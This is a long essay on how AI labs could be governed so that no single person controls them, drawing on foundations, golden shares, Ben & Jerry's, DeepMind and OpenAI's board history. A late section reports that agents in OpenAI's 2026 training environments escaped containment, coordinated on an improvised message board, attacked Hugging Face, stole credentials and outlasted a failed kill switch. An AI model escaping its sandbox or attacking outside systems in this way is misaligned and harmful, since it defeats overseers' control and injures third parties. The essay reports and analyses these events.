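A bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders would put a much larger stake, 50% of the equity in AI businesses, into a public fund. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee it. If a lab with Meta's share structure issued enough new one-vote shares for the fund to own half of it, a founder with Zuckerberg's holding would fall from 13.4% of the equity to 6.7%, and from about 61% of the votes to 42%. The fund would have 31% of the votes, so neither could win a vote alone, but together they could outvote everyone else.

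The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz also want partial public ownership, mainly to pay for harms such as mass layoffs (Avi-Yonah, *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposes government stakes in the labs but admits that the Sanders plan appeals even to some conservatives (Ma, 2026). The Cato Institute (2026) argues that both Sanders's plan and Trump's deals could become a means of state control. This seems right, since presidents of either party would inherit the stakes, and some Democrats are already considering their own version, according to International Business Times' *Trump's Corporate Investments Find Unexpected Fans Among Democrats* (2026).

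### What an AI veto would have to name

A veto meant to prevent one-person control should cover only the few decisions that could create that control or make it permanent. The following list is one possible set.

| Decision that needs consent | What the veto would prevent | What the lab could still do freely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying a frontier model's weights outside approved sites, including to the founder's other companies | A controller taking the models beyond the lab's rules | Move weights between approved data centres |
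| Abolishing a safety body, cutting its budget or ending outside evaluators' access | A controller removing the people most likely to object | Hire and manage ordinary staff |
| Giving one person most of the votes or the right to choose most directors | Control through new shares, pooled votes or inheritance | Issue ordinary shares to raise money |
| Merging the lab or granting an exclusive licence to its main models | Control passing to someone the charter doesn't bind | Sell access to customers |
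| Training a model to obey one person over the lab's published rules | A private workforce that never refuses | Adapt models for customers |
| Changing this list or who holds the veto | Repeal by the controller | Amend the rest of the charter |

The entry on mergers would have covered xAI's sale to SpaceX, which put the Grok models inside a company where Musk's position is almost impossible to challenge. The list deliberately omits model releases, because a holder who had to approve every release would be running much of the business. A regulator, which several bills in Congress would create, would be a better holder of that power.

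The holder should have to give reasons that a court can review, as in Belgium, and should have a fixed time to answer. The effect of silence could depend on the decision. If the holder doesn't respond to a request to move weights, the request should be refused, because nobody can undo the copying. If the holder doesn't respond to a proposed merger that would rescue a failing lab, the merger should be approved, because otherwise the holder could block the rescue by doing nothing.

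No politician should hold the veto alone. An independent body could hold it, perhaps with transfers abroad also requiring a government agency's agreement, but the Reuters trustees show that an independent body won't necessarily use its veto. Anthropic's trust has a stronger power than a veto because it elects directors and doesn't have to wait for a proposal to block.

The veto holder also needs to hear about a decision before the lab carries it out. US Steel announced its plans for Granite City, and a steelworks takes time to shut down, but a founder could have someone copy a model's weights in an afternoon without announcing it.

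## How older trusts, foundations and independent boards fared

A trust or foundation that holds most of a company's votes can replace its leaders, unlike the holder of a golden share. Some foundations have had that power for more than a century. OpenAI's nonprofit parent and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are recent versions of the same idea. The older bodies have been through more disputes, so they offer better evidence of when such a body can restrain a company's leaders.

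### Owners who cannot take the profits

An enterprise foundation, also called an industrial foundation, is a nonprofit body that controls a business. According to Copenhagen Business School, a founder creates one by permanently giving it a controlling stake in a company and a charter that sets out its goals. Nobody owns the foundation. Its board can reinvest the company's profits or give them to charity, but the directors can't pay the profits out to themselves.

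*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) reports that foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the brewer Carlsberg since 1882. Foundations that control companies are rare in the United States, where a 1969 tax law effectively stopped private foundations from holding more than 20% of a company's votes.

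Hansmann and Thomsen think most founders who give a foundation control of their company want the company to outlive them. Founders know they won't be alive to check whether their successors follow the charter, so they remove the successors' chance to profit from breaking it. At an AI lab, the same rule would remove money as a motive for misusing control, but people could still misuse it out of ambition or conviction.

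The rule also removes the people who would normally monitor the board. A Danish foundation's directors usually choose their own successors. They earn a fixed fee, about $13,000 a year on average, whatever the company's results. No buyer can take over the foundation, and private parties generally can't sue its directors for mismanagement. Two government offices check that foundations obey the law and their charters, but they can't intervene in business decisions and can replace a board only for gross violations. Directors who become lazy, or too friendly with the chief executive, could therefore stay that way for a long time. In the Netherlands, company managers have often used foundations to entrench their own control.

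Some arrangements reduce this problem. The Royal Danish Academy, a learned society, appoints the Carlsberg Foundation's board. Danish law lets a company's employees elect a third of the directors of the foundation that owns it, although employees did so at only 21% of the foundations that Hansmann and Thomsen examined. A proposed model law for European countries would require at least three directors, so that they can watch one another, and would make them disclose deals with insiders (Philea 2026).

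### What the Danish studies found

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 other Danish firms from 2003 to 2012. It estimated that a foundation-owned company had a 30% chance of surviving beyond 40 years, against 10% for the others. This comparison overstates the foundations' advantage, because a founder may wait 30 years before giving a company away, and companies that fail sooner never become foundation-owned. But even among companies that reached age 30, only 30% of the foundation-owned ones had disappeared by age 60, compared with 80% of the rest.

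A company that disappears in a merger counts as gone in these figures, just like one that goes bankrupt, so part of the gap is simply due to foundations seldom selling their companies. That reluctance to sell would be an advantage for a lab that wants to prevent a single buyer from controlling its models.

Foundation-owned companies also borrowed less. Owners' capital made up 52% of their assets on average, against 42% at other companies. Their managers stayed longer, which could be a sign of either patience or neglect. After adjusting for size, results and the number of managers, Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies lost 0.07 fewer managers a year than other firms. Their estimates imply that after a year of losses this difference disappeared, and foundation-owned companies lost about 0.07 more managers than family firms. The data don't separate dismissals from resignations,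 but many foundation boards do seem to act when a company is losing money.

Hansmann and Thomsen tried to find out which foundations make good owners. They scored 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 on "managerial distance", meaning how separate the foundation is from the company. A company got one point for each of six features:

- no more than two directors in common with the foundation
- some outside shareholders
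- a stock market listing
- a foundation that owns other companies too
- a foundation with its own offices
- a foundation with a general charitable purpose.

Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about one percentage point higher, a large difference given the average return of about 5%. The number of shared directors mattered most. Returns were highest where some of the foundation's directors, but no more than a quarter, also sat on the company's board, perhaps because a foundation's directors know too little about the company when none of them is on its board.

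Each additional point of distance also nearly doubled the odds that the chief executive changed in a given year. At companies with a distance score of zero, poor results had no significant effect on whether the chief executive left. So a foundation whose directors also run the company does little to check its managers. The OpenAI Foundation would do badly on that part of the score, because most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

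Success may create distance, for instance because a profitable company can more easily list its shares. Hansmann and Thomsen tested this with older data and found that a company's distance score in 1998 predicted its profits in the 2000s, but its profits in 1998 didn't predict its later score. This is good evidence against reverse causation, though a third factor, such as a founder with sound judgement, could still explain both. The link between distance and profits also became small and statistically insignificant when they excluded every company with outside shareholders. Those shareholders may have done some of the monitoring that seems to be credited to the foundation's structure.

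Researchers disagree about why directors with no financial stake do so well. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) argues that a shared purpose can serve many of the functions of shareholder control. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg) says the economic reasons for nonprofit control are still poorly understood. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that directors of a clearly separate foundation come to see its goals as their own.

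The Danish results may hold more widely. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) studied 296 listed companies from more than 40 countries and found that returns on assets were 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher at the foundation-owned ones. Several enterprise foundations, including Carlsberg's and Novo Nordisk's, helped fund the researchers, so a replication by people without such funding would be useful. The difference may also partly reflect which companies founders chose to hand to foundations. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that no founder could have foreseen profits over such a period.

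It is fairly safe to conclude that a company can do well for decades under nonprofit control. It is much less clear that the nonprofit would stop a chief executive from doing something profitable but dangerous, because these studies measure profits, debt and survival. Thomsen and colleagues also warn that the model suits companies that can fund most of their own growth, which few frontier labs can do.

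### Hershey, 2002: an official stops the trustees

The Milton Hershey School Trust supports a school for needy children and holds most of the votes in the chocolate company Milton Hershey founded. In July 2002 its trustees announced they wanted to sell the controlling stake because the trust had too much of its money in one company. Wrigley, the chewing gum maker, offered $12.5 billion for the company, according to Lincoln Daily News.

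People in the company's Pennsylvania home town objected, as did the state's attorney general, who was running for governor. No stockholder could have outvoted the trustees, but state attorneys general in the US supervise charities, and this one persuaded a local court to halt the sale temporarily. The trustees then abandoned the sale, and several resigned (HistPhil, 2025).

The attorney general argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* calls this argument novel and the legal battle "outrageous", because trustees normally owe their duty to the people a trust names, in this case the schoolchildren. Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the sale and fell to $65 after the trustees abandoned it. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) estimates that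 blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth.

Hansmann and Thomsen point out that Hershey's shares beat both its industry and the wider market over the four years around these events. This shows that the trust wasn't ruining the company, but it doesn't refute the $2.7 billion estimate, since a buyer might have paid more for a healthy company than its shares were worth under the trust. However, the estimate leaves out whatever the town would have lost.

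The trustees held a majority of the votes but could not do as they liked, because the state attorney general had both the legal standing and a reason to act. He was also campaigning for office, and an official who answers to voters may well protect local jobs more eagerly than the purpose in a trust's charter. Pennsylvania then required the attorney general to review any sale, but this did not solve the problem of supervising the trustees from day to day. HistPhil describes later accusations of self-dealing, repeated lawsuits and more intervention by the state.

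### Novo Nordisk, 2025: a foundation replaces the board

In 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation forced a change of leadership at Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Foundation controls 77% of the company's votes through its investment company, Novo Holdings. Novo Nordisk's share price had been falling since mid-2024, and the Foundation asked for more seats on the company's board and a faster change of chief executive, according to Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*. Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company who chaired the Foundation, joined the board as an observer. Mike Doustdar took over as chief executive in August.

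The two boards then disagreed about how many directors to replace. The company's board, chaired by Helge Lund, wanted to add a few people with particular skills and keep some continuity, while the Foundation wanted a much larger change. On 21 October the company called a special meeting of stockholders. Lund explained that the board had taken into account the Foundation's "control of the majority of votes" (Nordic Life Science, *Novo Nordisk Board Members leave*). He and six other directors stepped down on 14 November, and the stockholders elected Sørensen as chair (Novo Nordisk, 2025).

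The dispute took 24 days from the public announcement to the vote, and nobody needed to go to court. Lund's side may have had the better argument, but it had no way to win. Few of the devices in earlier sections have worked so quickly against a sitting board. However, the disagreement was about reviving a business, which any large investor might have fought over. It doesn't show that the Foundation would act as firmly to protect its charitable purpose at the expense of the company's profits.

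The outcome also made Sørensen chair of both Novo Nordisk, which he used to run, and the foundation that is supposed to judge how well the company is run. Deccan Herald's *Who's on Novo Nordisk's board after major shakeup* lists him as not independent. If the Foundation's directors became unhappy with the company's leadership, they would have to raise their concerns with their own chair.

Denmark has had trouble before with foundations sharing directors with the companies they own. Its law once required foundations that owned savings banks to share more than half of their directors with the bank. Some of these banks failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed the foundations for not watching them closely. In 2011 parliament reversed the rule and barred anyone from chairing both a savings bank and its foundation, but the ban doesn't cover drug companies.

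Sørensen has far less control than Musk or Zuckerberg because the Foundation holds the votes, and the rest of its board could presumably turn against him. He gave up the chair of Novo Holdings, which he had held since 2018, and told reporters that he would chair Novo Nordisk for at most three years, according to Asianet Newsable's *Novo Nordisk brings back former CEO to lead board*. Four employee-elected directors also stayed on the company's board. But a promise to leave after three years is weaker than a rule, and a more ambitious chair could use the same structure for much longer.

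### Ben & Jerry's: a board without the votes

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield sold their ice cream company to Unilever, a consumer goods group, in 2000. The merger agreement created an independent board with authority to protect the brand and its social mission. Because Unilever held the shares, the board's authority came from a contract rather than ownership.

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The next year Unilever arranged to sell the local business to Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman who would keep selling there. Ben & Jerry's sued to block the deal (Fortune, 2022), but the sale went ahead. In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued again, accusing Unilever of silencing its statements on social issues, which Unilever denies.

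In December 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, and kept 19.9% of it. The Ben & Jerry's board came under new rules the same month. A nine-year term limit, which counted years already served, forced out three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, who had joined in 2007. DiNapoli (2025), in *Ben & Jerry's board says more directors face removal*, reports that three others faced removal unless they completed training and met further conditions. The remaining independent directors tried to appoint a new colleague but say Magnum blocked the appointment. By late January 2026 six of the eight directors had gone, according to Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Only the chief executive and a Unilever appointee remained.

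Magnum gives a different account, accusing Mittal of "serious misconduct" and citing an audit that raised concerns about conflicts of interest at the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a related charity (VCPost's *Ben & Jerry's Board Reduced to Two Directors After Magnum's Misconduct Allegations* (2026)). Mittal has sued for defamation. According to BakeryAndSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026), Unilever calls the changes a lawful application of governance rules. The board existed to restrain the owner, and it could hardly do so once the owner decided who was eligible to sit on it. Many companies do limit directors' terms, though, and directors who serve for 18 years can become a problem themselves.

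The board has had only limited help from the law. In 2026 a federal judge in New York, Kevin Castel, ruled that the merger agreement did not let the independent directors or the Ben & Jerry's Foundation sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over payments they say they were owed, according to Euronext's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*. They may still win on the rules, but the owner has had effective control of the board while the case goes on.

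Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School draw nearly the opposite lesson from this history, warning that "self-appointed mission guardians" can impose large losses on investors and may not even advance the mission. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) compares the ice cream company with OpenAI and Anthropic, where investors also supply the money but don't have the final say on how much profit to give up for a mission. Investors in a lab have reason to worry about this, since directors who answer to nobody can be reckless as well as lazy. But the guardians' power at Ben & Jerry's lasted only until the owner seriously challenged it, so everyone else should worry that a lab's guardians have less power than they appear to.

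### DeepMind: a limit that never became binding

Google bought the AI lab DeepMind in 2014 for about $600 million and agreed to set up an ethics board, but never publicly named the board's members. DeepMind's founders later asked for a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that a single company shouldn't control such powerful technology.

Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making the lab independent again, according to their chronicler Sebastian Mallaby, whom Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) cites. Lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years. Google refused, and the talks ended in 2021 (Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid*).

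Google held all the decisive rights from the day it bought the company. The founders could have resigned, and their talent must have given them some influence, but they had no votes and no contract requiring Google to let them go. The best time to ask for a binding structure was before the sale, when Google still needed their signatures.

DeepMind did keep considerable informal freedom. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped aside as chief executive to concentrate on science. Several engineers told Fortune (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026) that without him the long-standing firewall between the lab and its parent might break down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. Google can end the lab's independence at any time, and if the engineers are right, that independence also depended on one respected person.

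### Votes, appointments, enforcers and money

| Case | Did the guardians hold the votes? | Could the company or its owner remove them? | Who prevailed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hershey, 2002 | Yes, a majority | No | The attorney general, over the trustees |
| Novo Nordisk, 2025 | Yes, 77% | No | The Foundation, over the company's board |
| Ben & Jerry's, since 2021 | No | Its owner did, and the directors dispute the legality | The owner, so far |
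| DeepMind, to 2021 | No | No independent body had power | Google |

The guardians who held votes could act without anyone's permission, while those who relied on an agreement had to persuade a judge. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, especially since the Hershey trustees had the votes and still lost. But they lost to a public official with legal authority over them, and neither Google nor Unilever faced anyone with that kind of authority acting for the people it had made promises to.

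Control over appointments may matter nearly as much as votes. Once Magnum could decide who was eligible to serve on the board, it didn't have to repeal the board's authority over the social mission. A lab that gives power to trustees therefore needs to protect the rules on their terms, qualifications and removal as carefully as it protects their power. Otherwise the chief executive or the main investor could add a training requirement or a retroactive term limit and wait for vacancies.

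Guardians also need their own money and advisers. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has an investment company with professional staff, so it can form its own view of the drug maker's problems and pay for a long dispute. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which joined the lawsuit against The Magnum Ice Cream Company in March 2026, gets its funding from a brand that company owns (Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026)). Money isn't enough without votes, as DeepMind's founders found when they had an offer of $1 billion.

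Giving trustees all of this makes it more important that someone oversees them. The same security that let the Novo Nordisk Foundation dismiss a board in under a month would protect its own directors if they made a serious mistake. Outside appointment, as at Carlsberg, is probably the best of the older remedies, because it works before anything has gone wrong. An attorney general usually hears about a problem only once it is public. The Reuters trustees needed no outsider's approval to waive their own ownership limit. A lab could let two or three unconnected institutions each appoint some of the trustees, so that no chair could gradually fill the board with allies.

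## OpenAI's nonprofit parent: the 2023 dismissal and the structure since 2025

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had most of the protections that the successful foundations had. No stockholder could outvote them, no parent company could change the rules on who was eligible to serve, and they had an undisputed right to dismiss the chief executive. They dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday, but by the following Tuesday night they had agreed to reinstate him, with most of them leaving the board.

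### What the board controlled in 2023

Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a charity. It was a non-stock corporation, so it had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors. In 2019 the nonprofit created a subsidiary that could take outside investment, but it capped investors' profits and kept the right to manage the subsidiary. Microsoft committed about $13 billion without getting a board seat. In its agreement with investors, OpenAI advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

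The board had shrunk from nine members to six during 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the president and board chair), and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The other three were the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Four votes made a majority, so the three outsiders needed one insider's vote to dismiss Altman.

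Sutskever cast the fourth vote. He testified in October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had written a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request. In it, he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak.

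### Five days in November

At noon on Friday 17 November the four directors told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him. They then told Brockman that he was losing his board seat but could keep his job, and he resigned that evening. Microsoft found out only shortly before the public did. In its statement, the board complained of Altman's lack of candour but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive.

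On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's financial, safety or security practices. Investors pressed the board to reverse it. The dismissal had also put in doubt a large purchase of employees' shares, which the investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead. The deal valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year, so many employees stood to lose a lot of money if Altman did not return.

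Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate his return, but the talks failed. Murati had by then sided with him, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research group.

On Monday, OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. About 500 people had signed by the morning and more than 700 of roughly 770 by the evening. Murati and Sutskever signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

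The two sides announced a deal late on Tuesday, and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. The share sale later went ahead.

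The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the full report. The lawyers had read more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. As Stokel-Walker notes, they attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. Altman rejoined the board the day OpenAI published the summary.

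That distinction is less reassuring than it sounds, because part-time directors can't supervise safety if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them, even if no particular model worries them. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The people who commissioned the review also had a potential conflict of interest, since they owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back.

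### Bad judgement or hollow power

Many people blame the directors for their own defeat. The directors surprised Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, refused to give staff their reasons, and twice chose an interim chief executive who would not back them. Shear, the second of these, reportedly threatened to quit unless the board documented its case. If poor judgement was the main cause, a board with the same powers could succeed next time by gathering evidence openly, explaining it, and finding a successor whom researchers respect.

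A more pessimistic explanation is that the board had little real power, because it could decide who ran OpenAI but could not make anyone work there. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it, so the staff could have moved to Microsoft and resumed much the same work under the same boss within weeks. If this is right, a well-prepared board would also have lost, only more slowly, and later boards would learn from the defeat never to try removing a chief executive.

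Murati's and Sutskever's behaviour supports the pessimists' view. They knew the complaints best, having supplied most of them, but still signed the letter once the company seemed likely to collapse. But most of the other signatories had never seen the memo, and some might have hesitated if they had. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's victory over its company's board is consistent with both accounts, because the foundation had planned its move for months and no rival with a licence to make Wegovy was waiting to hire the whole staff.

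The directors' mistakes probably explain why they lost so quickly and completely. But nobody had the legal power to remove them, and they could have refused to leave. They gave in because the alternative was to keep control of a charity whose subsidiary would have had almost no employees. In return, their formal rights got them a say in who replaced them, an investigation, and a board without Altman for a few months. That is about what one would expect if legal control gave them substantial bargaining power, but not enough to prevail.

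A lab could reduce this weakness by not letting one company be its main investor, computing supplier and technology licensee at once. OpenAI has partly done this. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing in 2025, but kept access to the models through 2032. OpenAI also now has thousands of employees, who would find it harder to all move at once, though a few dozen leading researchers moving might be enough to have the same effect.

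### How the restructuring nearly ended nonprofit control

Investors, who had no votes in 2023, then used their money to press for a change in the structure. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the investment into debt unless the company converted to a more conventional business, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a conversion under which the nonprofit would have kept a stake and given money to health, education and science, but lost control of the company.

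Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, had opened a review that October. Under Delaware law she represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits her and Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California, with prompting OpenAI to drop the plan in May 2025 and keep the business under the nonprofit. In OpenAI's own account, *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) similarly wrote that talks with the attorneys general had led the company to make several changes, and that these had improved it.

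The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI's revised restructuring plan proceed in October 2025, subject to about twenty conditions. Investors got ordinary shares, and the caps on their profits were removed. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, got the rights that now determine who controls OpenAI.

### Who can do what since October 2025

The Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI Group's equity, but its control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, which lets its board appoint every director of the Group and remove any of them at any time. The Group's directors choose and dismiss the chief executive. If the Foundation wanted the chief executive dismissed and the directors refused, it could replace them.

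The Group's directors must balance profit against the mission on most matters, as directors of any public benefit corporation do. But on safety and security they may consider only the mission, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or ..." (memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General, 2025).

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It began in May 2024 as an advisory committee to the full board, and OpenAI (2024) listed Altman among its first members. He left that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, took over as chair. The committee can now require safeguards and halt a model's release even if it passes the company's own risk tests. The chair cannot be a director of the Group but must receive the same information as its directors.

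| Decision | Who makes it | Who can stop or reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointing the Group's directors | The Foundation's board | Stockholders with two thirds of the votes, by removing directors (within limits) |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The Group's board | The Foundation, by replacing the directors |
| Releasing a model | Altman or his delegate | The Safety and Security Committee |
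| Selling the company, changing its mission or creating new shares that vote on directors | The Group | The Foundation, by refusing written approval |
| Giving up the Class N shares | The Foundation's board | A court, if an attorney general sues |

The last entry may be the most important. Under the memorandum, the Foundation keeps control only while it holds the Class N shares, and its board may decide to give them up. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to weaker Class N rights. That gives Attorney General Rob Bonta time to go to court but no veto. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the change. OpenAI's executives must also be available to meet his office every quarter.

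Outsiders also can't tell whether the committee could stop a training run. The agreements explicitly mention halting releases, but a model can do harm before its release. The committee also oversees "model development", and a contract between the Foundation and the Group is supposed to give it an effective right of approval over safety decisions. A broad contract would let the committee stop a training run, but OpenAI hasn't published the text.

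### Nine people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, make up the Group's entire board. The other two, Kolter and Paul Christiano, do not sit on the Group's board. Overruling the Group would take a majority of six Foundation directors, at least four of whom would have helped make the Group's decision or failed to stop it.

Both states required a second Foundation-only director within a year. California's version called for "at least one current" director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which seems to mean that someone would leave the Group's board. OpenAI instead appointed Christiano, a newcomer. He is a strong choice in other ways. The OpenAI Foundation points out that he led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government, and he has joined the safety committee. But no one left the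 Group's board when he was appointed, and it had gained two new directors in July.

The nine are also less detached from the business than the word "independent" suggests. Not For Private Gain (2026) found that six of the ten Foundation directors serving before Christiano joined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor's company Sierra, for instance, builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's Quora is a major OpenAI customer. The Group's board decides for itself whether such ties matter.

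OpenAI justifies this much overlap by saying that separate boards would lead to "fragmented governance", and directors who sit on both boards do know the company better. But the Danish foundations with the best results had no more than a quarter of their directors on the company's board, compared with 82% at OpenAI. Anthropic's trust avoids the problem by giving the right to choose directors to trustees who are separate from the board.

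The Foundation's wealth could also affect its judgement. Its stake is worth close to $200 billion, and it will receive more shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warns that this gives the committee's members a reason to favour speed. They can't keep any of the money, but they could easily persuade themselves that a richer charity would do more good.

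### What investors can do to the directors

The Group's charter also lets stockholders with two thirds of the votes remove directors, a power that OpenAI's public description of its structure omits. Stockholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

When the restructuring closed, shareholders other than the Foundation held 74% of the shares, including Microsoft's 27%. If each share carries one vote, they would have needed about nine tenths of their shares to reach a two-thirds majority, which would have been impossible without Microsoft. The Foundation could not have blocked them alone, since that takes more than a third of the votes.

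OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that if all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22.3%. Microsoft's would have fallen to about 23%, leaving everyone else with about 55%. The other investors would still need the support of Microsoft or the Foundation to remove anyone.

With nine directors on the board, investors could remove at most three in a year, so removing a majority would take more than a year. The Foundation would choose every replacement. Investors therefore can't take over the board this way, but they can punish individual directors. A director thinking of resisting a profitable release would know that investors could remove them, and that the Foundation might not want to reappoint someone whom most investors had just voted out.

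### Agents escape, and training stops

The structure faced its first serious safety failure in 2026. By early May, AI agents in OpenAI's training environments had found a way onto the internet, and from 12 May agents meant to work in isolation were exchanging messages on an improvised board. Not For Private Gain uses OpenAI's technical report and other public accounts to reconstruct what followed. Some staff saw the messages but didn't grasp what they meant. On 27 June the people responding to suspicious activity traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

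About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They ran code on its servers and stole internal credentials. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

Employees well below either board made these decisions. The mission-only rule binds directors, so it can't affect a choice that no director hears about. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the attack. That is a reasonable job, but it comes after the harm.

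OpenAI paused some of its training in August after deciding that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its risk rules. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources towards safety. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and launched Astra in September.

OpenAI paused training again within weeks. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reported that on 20 September a research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a computer can look up, and that the system meant to shut it down failed. OpenAI announced the pause five days later. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported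 the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Training restarted on 1 October.

News reports attributed both pauses to the company, without saying whether a particular person or the committee had ordered them. Altman at least seems to have been willing. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that he talked about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs at a staff meeting in September. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main set of risk rules, the company's leadership has the final say on which recommended safeguards to adopt, and the committee oversees those decisions. The pauses are therefore decent evidence that OpenAI's managers will accept some delay for safety, but they provide little evidence about whether the Foundation could impose a delay on unwilling managers.

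The committee had used its powers before these events. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what it sees. But managers may not have resisted because they respect its authority, or because it asked only for delays they could easily accept. The difference would become clear only if the committee tried to stop a release that Altman badly wanted.

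### The critics' assessment and OpenAI's answer

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed OpenAI against each of the states' conditions. It found OpenAI compliant on the Foundation's power over directors and the committee's power to halt releases, but potentially noncompliant on three others: putting the mission first in safety decisions, giving the Foundation enough staff and resources, and having a majority of independent directors.

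The complaint about resources is the most persuasive. The committee's members are part-time, and the critics found no public sign that anyone worked full-time to help them supervise the Group. The Foundation had no chief executive, though it had hired people to give away money. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the Group was the part that "ensures safety". If the chair sees the Foundation's work that way, the directors may not see themselves as a check on the company.

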